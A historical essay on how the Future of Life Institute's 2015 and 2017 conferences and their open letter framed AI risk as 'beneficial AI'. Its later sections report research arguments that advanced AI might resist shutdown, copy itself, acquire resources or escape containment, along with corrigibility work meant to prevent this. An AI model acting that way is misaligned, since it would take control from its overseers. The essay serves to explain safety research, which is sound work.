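# How the Future of Life Institute's 2015 Puerto Rico and 2017 Asilomar conferences framed AI risk as "beneficial AI"

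## How AI researchers and people worried about superintelligence stood apart before 2015

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is an American non-profit organisation that works on large-scale risks from new technology, especially artificial intelligence (AI). It held private conferences in Puerto Rico in January 2015 and at Asilomar, California, in January 2017, bringing AI researchers and company heads together with people who feared that a future AI system might escape human control. The first conference led to an open letter with a longer document on research priorities attached, and the second led to the Asilomar AI Principles, a list of 23 short statements. FLI described the aim of both conferences as "beneficial AI", meaning AI that does what people want and helps society. The name emphasises the goal over the danger, largely because few AI researchers before 2015 cared to discuss the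 danger in public.

### The vocabulary

AI safety is the study of how to make AI systems behave as people intend, and how to limit the harm when they do not. Much of it concerns systems already in use, but the dispute before 2015 was over long-term AI risk, meaning harm, up to human extinction, from future systems that match or exceed humans in most cognitive tasks. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of another permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects.

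A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best human minds in almost every field. One route to it is recursive self-improvement, in which a machine about as good as people at designing machines designs a better one, which then designs a better one still. Each round may be faster than the last. The mathematician I. J. Good proposed this "intelligence explosion" in 1965. The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge later used "Singularity" for the moment when humans create machines smarter than themselves, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil became its best-known enthusiast, as The New York Times' *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009) recounted.

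Value alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match human values or intentions. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the field's standard textbook, explained why this is hard in *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014), a set of notes by the charity evaluator GiveWell. Designers could try to write the goal as a utility function, a formula that ranks outcomes, but nobody knows how to write one that never recommends something terrible. They could instead train the system with rewards, but deciding when to give a reward raises the same difficulty. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's standard illustration is a machine with the goal of making paperclips, which turns everything within reach into paperclips, including people, because nothing in its goal counts against doing so. Many of the sceptics missed that the machine could do this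 without malice.

### The AAAI panel of 2008–09

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) is the main scientific society of AI researchers. In 2008 its president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, set up a Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members, including leading figures in the field such as Andrew Ng, Sebastian Thrun, Tom Mitchell, Barbara Grosz, Oren Etzioni and Margaret Boden. None of the members came from the organisations that campaigned over superintelligence.

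The panel began partly as a reply to outsiders. Horvitz told The New York Times that he had thought a statement necessary because of "the rising voice of the technorati" and of people very concerned about intelligent machines. He said technologists were replacing religion, with ideas that recalled the Rapture, the belief of some Protestants that God will carry the faithful up to heaven at the end of time.

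Nineteen panel members met in February 2009 at Asilomar, where FLI would hold its own conference eight years later. The chairs wanted the meeting to recall the one held there in 1975, when molecular biologists discussed the hazards of recombinant DNA, but they were careful not to take the comparison too far. The biologists had met during a moratorium on their own experiments, while a new technique was advancing fast. Horvitz and Selman (2009) wrote in their interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, that AI faced no such emergency and that its scientists openly called the pace of progress somewhat disappointing.

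One of the panel's three subgroups took up pace, concerns and control. Its members expressed "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity", and any large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems. They still agreed that more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex computational systems would be valuable, so as to minimise unexpected outcomes. *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015), FLI's first research document, later quoted this passage. Some members also wanted technical work on what "intelligence explosion" meant. The group also proposed outreach to tell the public about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and to turn attention to shorter-term problems. Horvitz and Selman thus combined reassurance with a request for research that made sense even to readers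 who were not reassured.

Not every member shared the "overall" view. David McAllester, who chaired that subgroup, told the computer scientist Lance Fortnow that he expected an "AI Chain Reaction", in which a computer bootstraps itself to a better self and then repeats the step. Fortnow recorded the conversation in a blog post, *The Singularity* (2009). McAllester would not commit to a date, but thought that machines could outthink humans within a couple of decades and certainly would eventually. Fortnow disagreed, writing that people "are more than Turing machines", that is, more than anything a computer program could reproduce. Other members left the meeting concerned about more immediate problems. Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon University told The New York Times that it had made him want to speak out, chiefly about the amount of data that others were collecting on people's private lives.

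### Why researchers kept away

AI researchers who had lived through one of the field's slumps had reason to distrust anyone who announced superhuman machines, whether as a promise or a threat. Müller and Bostrom (2016) recall in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* that AI's founders conjectured in 1955 that a machine could simulate every feature of intelligence, and were soon promising general human-level AI within a few decades. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill delivered a damning survey of the field to Britain's Science Research Council, and British funding for AI shrank. More booms and slumps followed, and researchers came to call the slumps "AI winters".

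In *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat*, published by Robohub in November 2014, the roboticist Rodney Brooks called worry about intentionally evil AI "pure fear mongering". He cited an analysis of 95 predictions of human-level AI made since 1950, in which experts did no better than laymen and both tended to expect it 15 to 25 years from when they made the prediction. Brooks concluded that everyone was guessing. His own guess was that, with spectacular luck, the next thirty years would bring AI with the intentions of a lizard. He argued that a malevolent AI would need intent and a deep understanding of people, and that deep learning supplied neither. This is a fair objection to film robots but a weaker one to the paperclip machine, since a system can do great harm without hating anyone. Brooks's doubts about how soon any machine would understand the world well enough to outwit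 people still apply to the paperclip machine.

Film portrayals of robots did much to keep AI researchers apart from people worried about superintelligence. GiveWell recorded Russell's view that the subject had for years belonged to science fiction and to a fringe of the AI community, usually people without strong technical credentials. Experts who had invested their careers in the benefits of AI sometimes took talk of risk as an attack on the field by technophobes. Working on an abstract future problem also took time away from current projects. After running a workshop called "The Big Picture" in the late 1990s, Russell had the impression that most of his colleagues did not want to think about the long-term effects of success. But he considered the main obstacle to be the lack of a technical framework for studying the question rigorously. Without one, even a scientist who took the risk seriously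 might find no way to work on it.

Fear of outside interference is harder to document than the rest. The clearest sign of it is in Horvitz's *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (2014), the founding memo of a long-running Stanford project that grew out of the AAAI panel. Horvitz asked whether anxiety about loss of control, which some considered premature or erroneous, might lead to "a slow down or shutdown of important AI research". He did not explicitly mention regulation there. He thought delay also harmed people, since hospitals were failing to use AI methods that already worked, and he expected such missed opportunities to continue to outweigh the harms that others feared. In 2009, Paul Berg, the biologist who had organised the 1975 meeting, had drawn a different lesson from genetically modified food. He told The New York Times that scientists who wait too long to engage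 the public find the two sides entrenched and talking past each other.

### How far apart the two sides really were

Researchers' opinions varied more than the public quarrel suggests. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom sent a questionnaire to about 550 people in four groups. They asked each person to suppose that machines able to do most human professions would exist at some point, and to divide 100 per cent among five long-run outcomes for humanity. Participants in conferences on artificial general intelligence, who want to build human-level AI directly, gave an average of 24 per cent to the worst outcome, "existential catastrophe". Members of the Greek AI association gave it an average of 6 per cent, and the 29 respondents from a list of the hundred most-cited AI authors gave it 8 per cent.

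Eight per cent is a high probability for a catastrophe of that size, but the estimate is unreliable because 71 of the hundred people surveyed did not answer, and those who thought the question confused were the most likely to ignore it. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI for decades, refused in writing, calling the questionnaire biased and any discussion of imminent superintelligence misguided. Müller and Bostrom wrote again to some of those who had not answered and got three more replies, too few to show whether the rest held different views. If the 8 per cent is even roughly right, though, researchers stood apart from people worried about superintelligence partly because of what they would discuss and work on, and less because of what they privately believed.

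Researchers could expect human-level AI soon without fearing it. In 2011 Alexander Kruel, who wrote for LessWrong, a forum that often discussed the risk, began emailing academics a fixed set of questions. In his *Q&A with experts on risks from AI 3*, Pei Wang gave even odds on AI roughly as good as humans at science and engineering by 2030. But he dismissed the idea that such a system could rewrite itself into something vastly superhuman within a few years, because the scenarios he had seen rested on wrong or unsupported assumptions. Wang mainly doubted that an intelligence explosion would happen, and the date of human-level AI hardly mattered to his argument. Russell, by contrast, remembered the AAAI panel as having concluded that the technology was too far off to be of present concern. His account was looser than what the panel's chairs wrote, which expressed scepticism about the explosion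 itself.

### 2014

In January 2014 Google bought DeepMind, a London company whose founders, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, had set out to build general AI. On 1 May the physicist Stephen Hawking, with Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, wrote in *The Independent* that success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last, unless people learned to avoid the risks. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out that summer and made the case for worry at length and in academic terms. In the autumn the entrepreneur Elon Musk said that AI researchers were "summoning the demon". Ford (2018), in *Architects of Intelligence*, quotes the line and notes that none of the very prominent public figures who weighed in was an AI expert. People like Brooks saw the warnings the same way.

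Opinion among AI researchers had shifted for other reasons. In *Intelligence Explosion*, slides for a talk about five years after the panel he had co-chaired, Selman recalled that in 2009 the panel's members had seen "no high urgency" and had found the warnings from outside AI too alarmist. By the time of the talk, a good fraction of researchers thought that progress was accelerating dramatically. Selman's main reason was that machine perception had begun to work after more than fifty years of trying, which gave older planning and reasoning methods the sights and sounds they had always assumed somebody would supply. Google, Facebook and Baidu were also spending on a scale new to the field. Selman added that researchers had no consensus on how to respond.

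Tegmark, who teaches at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), started FLI that spring with the physicist Anthony Aguirre; Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who gave money to research on existential risk; and two doctoral students, Victoria Krakovna and Meia Chita-Tegmark. They launched it in an MIT lecture hall on 24 May with an event titled "The Future of Technology: Benefits and Risks". *FLI launch event @ MIT* (Tegmark, 2014) stated the purpose as improving the chances of reaping the benefits of new technology and avoiding its risks, and the programme covered synthetic biology as well as AI. FLI billed Tallinn to speak on "long-term AI and singularity scenarios", whereas the AAAI panel had put the word "singularity" in quotation marks. FLI was friendly to AI research from the start, and its staff still write in *Our people* that the way to a safer future is to support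 safety research, not to impede the technology.

### What could they all sign?

People who wanted answers from AI researchers were already choosing their words carefully. Müller and Bostrom kept "singularity", "artificial general intelligence" and "artificial intelligence" out of their definition to avoid tying the questionnaire to certain groups, and coined "high-level machine intelligence" instead. Kruel had first asked how important it was to make AI "provably friendly". After readers told him that the academics would not know what he meant, he asked instead how important it was to research the risks. Horvitz wrote the loss-of-control section of his memo largely as questions, asking whether such outcomes were possible and, if so, how they might arise. Sceptics could endorse such questions, and Horvitz also gave them a reason to support a study, since it might calm the anxieties by showing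 that the feared outcomes were infeasible.

An open letter had to win over people who were harder to persuade than the respondents to a questionnaire. DeepMind's founders were trying to build the technology in question and now worked for Google, so they could hardly call for a halt. Yann LeCun had run Facebook's AI laboratory since the end of 2013. His bluntest remarks on the subject came much later. In 2024 he told the *Wall Street Journal* that the supposed threat to humanity was "complete B.S.", as TechSpot reported, and in Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026) he still saw nothing in AI qualitatively different from earlier technological revolutions. He probably would not have signed a forecast of extinction in 2014.

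By contrast, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had argued for more than a decade that a superintelligence would probably destroy humanity unless its makers first worked out how to give it safe goals. He called the solution "Friendly AI", and Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) lists describing its open problems as quickly as possible as his next task. He would not have supported the AAAI panel's view that radical outcomes were unlikely, and LeCun would not have supported any stated date or probability of disaster.

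Russell had told GiveWell in February 2014 that the best start might be a retreat of a week or two, where about a dozen researchers would work out a technical framework. He thought government funders could follow once there was something to fund. Selman wrote in his slides that a ban on the underlying technologies would be hard to achieve, and that researchers could more easily agree on safeguards to keep a system's behaviour within acceptable bounds. Researchers could do the work either man proposed without accepting a forecast. A text based on these proposals would have to ask for work that LeCun could regard as ordinary engineering and Yudkowsky as a start on the real problem, in words that Google employees could sign.

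## The Puerto Rico conference and the wording of the open letter

FLI tried to produce such a text in Puerto Rico, where about 80 people met at a San Juan hotel from Friday 2 to Monday 5 January 2015. By the time they left, "essentially everyone had signed the open letter", according to *2015*, FLI's review of its year (Conn, 2015). The letter has four paragraphs and about 450 words, and the signers did not state in it how dangerous AI might become.

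### Three days in San Juan

The organisers called the meeting "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges". The Future of Life Institute's web page *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists a scientific organising committee of eleven, nine of whom worked in AI. The members included Horvitz and Selman, who chaired the AAAI panel, Russell, the three founders of DeepMind, and Peter Norvig, then Google's director of research and Russell's co-author on the standard textbook. Tegmark represented FLI. Nobody on the committee came from MIRI or from the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research group at Oxford.

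Tallinn, who was more worried about AI than most of the committee, funded the conference, according to Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's *The Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2015). Ó hÉigeartaigh ran the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, which Tallinn had co-founded and which also supported the conference.

The guests came from both camps and from several professions outside them. The Future of Life Institute's booklet of participants' biographies, *The Future of AI*, includes Tom Mitchell and Margaret Boden from the AAAI panel, AAAI's president Thomas Dietterich, and Richard Sutton, who had developed much of the theory of learning from rewards. It also includes Bostrom, Vernor Vinge and several MIRI researchers. Google sent researchers, its general counsel and a manager from its public policy team. Economists, lawyers, moral philosophers, investors and Elon Musk also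 attended.

The programme had five three-hour sessions, one of them on superintelligence. Saturday began with introductory talks on law, economics, human-level AI and the long-term future, with Russell giving the last. The afternoon session covered jobs and the economy, and Monday morning's covered the law. As an example for the Monday session, the organisers wrote that if driverless cars halved the 32,000 annual deaths on American roads, their makers would face 16,000 lawsuits and receive no thanks.

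On Sunday morning Hassabis, Mitchell and Dileep George of the AI company Vicarious spoke on how and when researchers might create human-level AI. The organisers told them to leave what would happen next, and whether machines would have goals, to a four o'clock session titled "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" Sceptics could thus debate the timing of human-level AI in the morning without having to take a position on catastrophe. Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn and Musk gave the talks at the later session, and Yudkowsky sat on the panel with Vinge, Shane Legg of DeepMind and the roboticist Murray Shanahan. The organisers' list of questions included whether "friendly AI", Yudkowsky's term, was possible, feasible or likely.

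FLI invited no reporters and kept the conference quiet until it was over. It had planned the meeting for at least six months, and even after the letter came out it would not give the press a full list of attendees, as a reporter complained in Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015). Participants met under what FLI called Chatham House Rules, but its version was stricter than the usual rule, which lets people repeat what they heard as long as they do not identify the speaker. At the conference, nobody could share a talk or statement without the speaker's permission.

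FLI's stated reason was to allow "candid and constructive discussions". A Google employee who speculated about losing control of an AI would have made headlines, and a professor who admitted to some worry risked being associated with what colleagues considered a fringe. Most speakers posted their slides soon afterwards, as Galef (2015) announced in *AI Conference* on 11 January. The slides don't show how others responded, so outsiders depend on the participants who chose to write about the weekend, most of whom had wanted more safety research before they arrived.

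### What the participants thought they had agreed

Tegmark wrote in his book *Life 3.0*, as quoted in SuperSummary's study guide, that the goal was to move the conversation "from worrying to working". People would stop "bickering about how worried to be" and agree on research projects that they could start right away. If Tegmark is right, the organisers deliberately left open how large the danger was, because researchers could begin without settling it. He was writing in 2017, already knowing that the conference had gone well, but the letter's last words, about research that "can be pursued today", closely fit his account.

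According to the Future of Humanity Institute, the first drafts of the letter and the attached research document were written by Russell, Tegmark and Daniel Dewey, a researcher in machine superintelligence at the institute. A participant's entry on the institute's site (Future of Humanity Institute, 2015) describes the letter as one that circulated at the conference. Selman also contributed to both texts, according to Popular Science, so at least one contributor had strong doubts about an intelligence explosion.

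In *An Astounding Year* (2015), MIRI's Nate Soares recalled that he arrived expecting objections to the idea that superintelligent machines pose a serious risk. Instead, he found "a rapidly-formed consensus that many challenges lie ahead" and a shared wish to work on a response. He thought the conference might one day be called the birthplace of the field of AI alignment. Soares was addressing MIRI's donors the day before a fundraiser, which is a reason to discount some of his enthusiasm. But he described the agreement carefully, reporting a consensus about challenges without claiming that anyone had dropped an objection to the idea of serious risk.

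Bostrom's institute was just as pleased, calling it "very exciting" that research it had pushed hard for was winning greater attention and acceptance among AI researchers. Open Philanthropy, a funder that sent staff to the conference, was somewhat more reserved. Its *Future of Life Institute — General Support* said that the meeting had attracted prominent people with no earlier record of interest in AI safety and "seemed" to lead many of them to take the subject more seriously.

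Ó hÉigeartaigh directed a centre with "existential risk" in its name, but he wrote mostly about near-term problems. He asked what happens when machines take over large parts of the labour market, and whether courts can assign blame when a self-driving car crashes. As an example of a system that had already surprised its makers, he cited the trading algorithms in the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010. He thought human-level AI was at least decades away and possibly centuries, but said people would need that time because they could not assume they would get it right by default. That paragraph could appeal both to readers who thought the danger remote and to those who thought it grave.

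Selman described the purpose of the letter very differently from Soares. He told Popular Science that the letter was meant to calm hysteria in the press and raise near-term concerns. Superintelligence was one thing people could worry about, he said, "but it's not that big of a worry for us". He thought a few people might usefully try to define the problem, much as theoretical physicists calculate the effects of a cosmic cataclysm. Viktoriya Krakovna, one of FLI's founders, was alarmed that reporters had written about almost nothing but superintelligence. She said FLI had wanted to show that AI researchers were responsible people trying to build beneficial machines.

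Soares and Selman attended the same meeting and signed the same letter, but Soares saw it as the start of serious work on superintelligence, while Selman saw it as a way to quieten talk of the subject.

### The four paragraphs

The letter has the same main title as the attached document, *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence*, followed by "An Open Letter". Forms of the word "benefit" appear six times in its four paragraphs, and "pitfalls" appears once. The words "risk", "danger", "safety", "superintelligence" and "singularity" do not appear. "Long-term" occurs only in the name of the AAAI panel, and "control" only in "control theory", a branch of engineering. These counts cannot prove what the drafters intended, but the word choice is unlikely to be accidental, because one of them worked on superintelligence professionally.

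The opening paragraph, nearly a third of the letter, is a short history of the field that AI researchers would have had little reason to dispute. According to the letter, researchers had concentrated for about 20 years on building intelligent agents, meaning systems that perceive and act in some environment. The letter informally defines intelligence as "the ability to make good decisions, plans, or inferences". It credits shared theory, more data and more computing power with successes in "component tasks", and gives six examples, including speech recognition and walking robots.

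The definition leaves out intent, which Brooks thought a dangerous AI would need, so the paperclip machine fits it. A sceptic would have read the same lines as a summary of Russell's textbook, which also presents AI as the study of intelligent agents.

The letter's second paragraph describes a "virtuous cycle" in which, once a technique leaves the laboratory and becomes valuable, small improvements are worth large sums, which attract more investment in research. Someone who feared a race between companies might not call it virtuous. The letter then claims "a broad consensus" on only two modest points, that AI research is "progressing steadily" and that its impact on society will probably grow. The word "steadily" suited both researchers who saw progress accelerating dramatically and those who did not.

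The second paragraph also justifies the research with hope for what AI could achieve. According to the letter, everything civilisation has to offer is a product of human intelligence, so nobody can predict what people might achieve with AI to magnify it, and an end to disease and poverty is "not unfathomable". It is therefore important to study how to reap the benefits "while avoiding potential pitfalls". The paragraph does not specify what these pitfalls are, how serious they might be or when they might occur.

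The sentence about civilisation had appeared almost word for word in Russell and Tegmark's earlier *Independent* article with Hawking and Wilczek, where it led up to the warning about humanity's last event. In that article, the four men imagined a technology "developing weapons we cannot even understand", and wrote that its long-term impact would depend on whether anyone could control it at all. The University of Georgia's *Newsletter 2015* (2015) quotes these lines and points out that all four also signed the FLI letter, which it calls "rather modest". Two of the letter's three drafters had published the darker version in a newspaper eight months earlier and kept only the hopeful half for the letter, which is the best evidence that its restraint was a choice about wording.

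The letter's largest claim is in its third paragraph, where the drafters wrote that AI researchers had so far worked mostly on techniques that are "neutral with respect to purpose", and that attention to the benefit of society would be a "significant expansion of the field". Anyone who signed accepted that AI researchers should concern themselves with what their systems are for, which many engineers would have considered somebody else's job. To make this easier to accept, the drafters cited the AAAI panel as a precedent and said that "such considerations" had motivated it, a generous reading given how sceptical the panel had been. But citing the panel showed AI researchers that their own society had taken up the subject years earlier, and it made the letter easier for the panel's two chairs to sign.

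About three quarters of the way through, the letter recommends research to make "increasingly capable" systems robust and beneficial. The attached document gives examples, drawing on subjects from economics, law and philosophy to computer security. The fourth paragraph calls such research important and timely, and says that concrete directions "can be pursued today". The word "today" made a forecast unnecessary, because someone who expects human-level AI in 2040 and someone who never expects it can agree about what a graduate student might usefully work on this year.

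### "Our AI systems must do what we want them to do"

This clause is the central point of the letter. It follows a colon in the third paragraph and explains "robust and beneficial". It sounds too obvious to need saying, since no one would seem to want an AI system that does something else.

Selman gave the example of a mortgage company whose machine-learning system might dig so deep into an applicant's data that it invades the person's privacy and perhaps breaks the law, though nobody told it to. He told Popular Science that people often give such systems fairly high-level goals, and that it is reasonable to study how to stop them from reaching those goals by dramatically unexpected means. Yudkowsky could have said nearly the same about a superintelligence. The lender's software and the paperclip machine fail in the same way, by pursuing a stated goal through means their owners would have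 forbidden had they thought of them. The two sides therefore agreed on a real problem. They disagreed over how capable the systems would become, which the letter's phrase "increasingly capable" left open.

The sceptics who signed conceded little, because they did not have to accept that superintelligence is possible, that it would be dangerous, or that anybody should slow down. Several continued to express their earlier views. Popular Science's *Why Artificial Intelligence Will Not Obliterate Humanity* reported that George, the ninth name on the list, maintained that AI researchers were "a long way away" from building anything that should concern the public. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) reported that Oren Etzioni, the head of the Allen Institute for AI and the fifteenth name, called the fear of machine intelligence a "Frankenstein complex". Their signatures are good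 evidence that they wanted AI systems to work properly, but no evidence that they had changed their minds about extinction.

Those who feared extinction did not give up any beliefs either. Yudkowsky did not have to say that disaster was unlikely or that mortgage software mattered more. But he and his colleagues did give up the chance to present their reason for the research to the public with the support of AI's leading scientists. Readers could not have learned from the letter alone that some of the signers expected AI to kill everyone unless the research succeeded.

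How much that omission matters depends on whether the two sides need the same research. If methods that keep a lender's system within bounds also work on a machine far cleverer than its designers, then research funded for the sceptic's reasons also addresses the believer's concerns. MIRI doubted this, and worked on mathematical problems that it thought were specific to smarter-than-human systems. If MIRI was right, AI researchers could follow the letter's recommendations for years without working on the problem that led Yudkowsky to sign it.

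The clause also doesn't define "we," which might mean a system's owner, its users or humanity, and these often want different things. A robot that helps its owner commit a burglary does what its owner wants, but it isn't beneficial. By joining "beneficial" to "what we want" with a colon, the drafters treated the two as the same in that sentence. The signers applied "must" to the machines, and recommended only research "aimed at" making them comply. They set no budget or deadline, and no company that signed promised to hold back a system that failed.

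Tegmark's remark about "bickering" suggests that the drafters deliberately avoided saying how large the danger was. There is no comparable evidence about the word "we". They may have left it vague to avoid a quarrel over whose wishes count, or they may just have been trying to be brief.

### The order of the names

Russell is listed first on the letter, followed by Dietterich, the president of AAAI. Next come Horvitz, Selman, Francesca Rossi, who was president of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, and the founders of DeepMind and Vicarious. LeCun is eleventh, just ahead of Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the other two best-known researchers in deep learning. None of these three appears in FLI's group photograph or participant booklet, so they had probably not heard the discussion in San Juan, which made the letter's wording more important. Musk is 37th and Bostrom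 45th. Five MIRI staff are 47th to 51st, including Yudkowsky at 48th, and Dewey, who helped draft the letter, is 54th.

AAAI's *AI Magazine* reprinted *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* in its Winter 2015 issue with a longer list of signatories, and the editor wrote that the earliest names appeared in the order people had signed. This is hard to believe, because on 11 January CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) counted "over 70" signatories, including Tegmark, yet the magazine lists him 100th. The names also fall into groups, with AI researchers first, then entrepreneurs and investors, then scholars from other fields, then MIRI and Bostrom's colleagues, so somebody almost certainly sorted them. The sorting need not have been a slight, since Hawking, the most famous person on the list, is 46th. But a journalist or sceptical professor who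 read only the first twenty names would have seen the heads of the field's main associations, the people who wrote its textbook and the founders of its most ambitious company, and nobody from an organisation that campaigned over superintelligence.

FLI's page for the letter gives its publication date as 28 October 2015, but CSER had already printed the full text on 11 January. The most likely explanation is that the page took its date from FLI's new website, which Conn mentions was rebuilt that October.

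Signature counts vary because people kept signing. The letter had "over 70" signatures on 11 January, more than five thousand when the Future of Humanity Institute wrote its account, and nearly seven thousand when *AI Magazine* went to press. FLI's page gives both "over 8,000" in the text and 11,251 in a counter at the top. The larger figures are weak evidence of opinion among AI researchers. The magazine's editor noted that the signers by then included filmmakers, artists, journalists and health-care workers, few of whom could have judged whether there were concrete research directions to pursue.

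## The research priorities document: long-term risk restated as engineering problems

The signers of the open letter recommended research in general terms and left the examples to the attached document. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark kept revising that document after the letter came out. One version of *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* is dated 23 January 2015, twelve days after CSER published the letter, and has eight pages of text and four of references. Its first page follows the letter closely but adds the aim of making AI robust "in the sense that the benefits are guaranteed", a stronger promise than any in the letter.

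"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" describes the rest of its contents as examples and "by no means" an exhaustive list, so signers could think any single item foolish and still stand by their signatures. It starts with the familiar subjects of unemployment, lawsuits over driverless cars, autonomous weapons and privacy, then turns to computer science. Machines that surpass people appear only near the bottom of page five.

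### Four ways to get a machine wrong

In the computer-science part, the drafters sorted the ways an AI system can fail under four headings:

1. Verification: proving that a system has certain formal properties. ("Did I build the system right?")
2. Validity: making sure that a system which meets its formal requirements does nothing unwanted all the same. ("Did I build the right system?")
3. Security: preventing unauthorised people from manipulating the system.
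4. Control: keeping meaningful human control over the system once it is running. ("OK, I built the system wrong, can I fix it?")

By 1984, the software engineer Barry Boehm had already put the questions about verification and validity to programmers in nearly the same words, and anyone who had worked on aircraft software would have recognised them.

A verification proof has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". Engineers had completed such proofs for substantial programs, including seL4, the core of an operating system, which one team had checked mathematically against its specification to give a strong guarantee against crashes. AI systems are harder to verify, because a robot acts in a world that its designers know only in part, while an ordinary program runs on a machine that its programmers know completely. If the robot also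 learns, its designers cannot inspect its final behaviour in advance, and the statistical guarantees available at the time needed impractically large samples. Sceptics were still comfortable with this kind of work. In his San Juan slides, Selman had proposed provable constraints on a system's behaviour as a safeguard, calling this "the system verification problem".

A sound proof can still mislead if the assumption φ is false or the requirement ψ is a bad one. For example, a robot proved never to fall downstairs, assuming that its sensors see every edge, may still fall down a glass staircase. To illustrate a bad requirement, the drafters took an example from Russell and Norvig's textbook. A robot vacuum cleaner that can empty its own container is asked to clean up as much dirt as possible, so it cleans the floor, dumps the dirt and cleans it up again, over and over. If the room holds 100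 grams of dirt, a robot that cleans it once and stops, as its owner hoped, collects 100 grams. One that dumps its load and starts again nine times collects 1,000 grams, which makes it ten times as good by the stated requirement. The requirement should have been about how clean the floor is.

Verification would not catch this mistake, since an engineer could correctly prove that the robot maximises the dirt it collects. The engineer cannot verify ψ itself because, as the document acknowledges on page four, nobody has a separate formal definition of "beneficial" or "desirable" to check it against. The document adds that writing a correct specification is often harder than writing correct code. This is hard to reconcile with the guaranteed benefits on page one.

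Better security would not help with the vacuum cleaner either, because nobody has hacked it. The security items in this part are ordinary, such as reducing the kind of flaw behind the 2014 Heartbleed bug. A person can control a vacuum cleaner by picking it up and switching it off. The document's own example of a control problem was a driverless car that has to return control to a person who may not be paying attention.

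### The same headings for stronger machines

The long-term part opens with a "frequently discussed long-term goal of some AI researchers", which is to build systems that learn with human-like breadth and surpass people at most cognitive tasks. The document thus presents human-level AI as the profession's own ambition, and the only effect it states is "a major impact on society". It then returns to verification, validity, security and control, in the same order as before.

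| Heading | For ordinary systems | For systems that surpass people |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Prove that a driverless car's software meets its specification | Prove that a system still meets its specification after rewriting itself many times |
| Validity | Give the vacuum cleaner the right requirement | Get a system to learn human values and apply them correctly in unfamiliar situations |
| Security | Keep intruders out of the system | Keep the system itself inside a "container" |
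| Control | Hand a car back to its driver | Build a system that lets people switch it off |

Anyone who accepted the questions in the middle column would have found it hard to dismiss those in the right-hand column as science fiction, because they are the same questions applied to a more capable machine. Some of the wording is also the same. The phrase "meaningful human control" came from the debate over autonomous weapons, where campaigners wanted a person to remain responsible for each attack. The document uses it in that sense on page three, applies it to vehicles on page five, and on page seven describes general AI systems that would make such control harder to maintain.

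The continuity is strongest for validity, since the vacuum cleaner fails in the same way as the paperclip machine. It is weaker for security, because computer security ordinarily assumes an outside attacker, while the long-term items concern a system that might itself try to escape. The drafters described this as defending against attacks from "within", and expected it to raise "interesting and profitable questions" for the field. They cited Roman Yampolskiy's paper *Leakproofing the Singularity* for the idea of containers.

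### From drives to subgoals

Four ideas in the long-term part came largely from Omohundro, Bostrom and MIRI, whose earlier versions were much more alarming. Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher who also signed the open letter, was the main source for the section on control. In *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence*, Omohundro (2007) argued that self-improvement gives a system "four natural drives", including efficiency, self-preservation and the acquisition of resources. He presented the paper in San Francisco at the Singularity Summit, which MIRI convened under its former name, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. About 600 people attended and, according to Bailey (2007) in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets*, pondered whether a machine might turn the whole Earth, including its people, into material for computing.

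Resistance to shutdown is the clearest case. Omohundro (2008) argued that, without special precautions, a robot built to play chess "will resist being turned off" and will try to break into other machines and copy itself. It would resist even without a fear of death, because it can't win games while it is off and so would avoid plans in which somebody switches it off. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark repeated this reasoning. They wrote that avoiding conditions which stop a system from pursuing its task is "a natural subgoal", and that this "could become problematic" if people wished to deactivate the system or give it another purpose. They recommended work on "corrigible" systems, MIRI's term for systems that do not resist such changes, and thought it might be possible to design a utility function that gives a machine no reason to avoid being switched off.

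The chess robot would also acquire resources "without regard for anyone else's safety". The document describes acquiring "fungible resources", which include information, freedom of action and safety from disruption, as another natural subgoal that "could lead to undesired consequences". The drafters connected it with a 1995 journal article by Kristian Hammond and two colleagues on "stabilization", in which an agent's actions gradually make its surroundings suit it better. Rebuilding a planet to suit a paperclip factory would be an extreme case. The drafters suggested studying two remedies: giving a system goals of limited scope, which Bostrom called "domestic", and making it care much less about the distant future, so that it has little to gain from accumulating resources.

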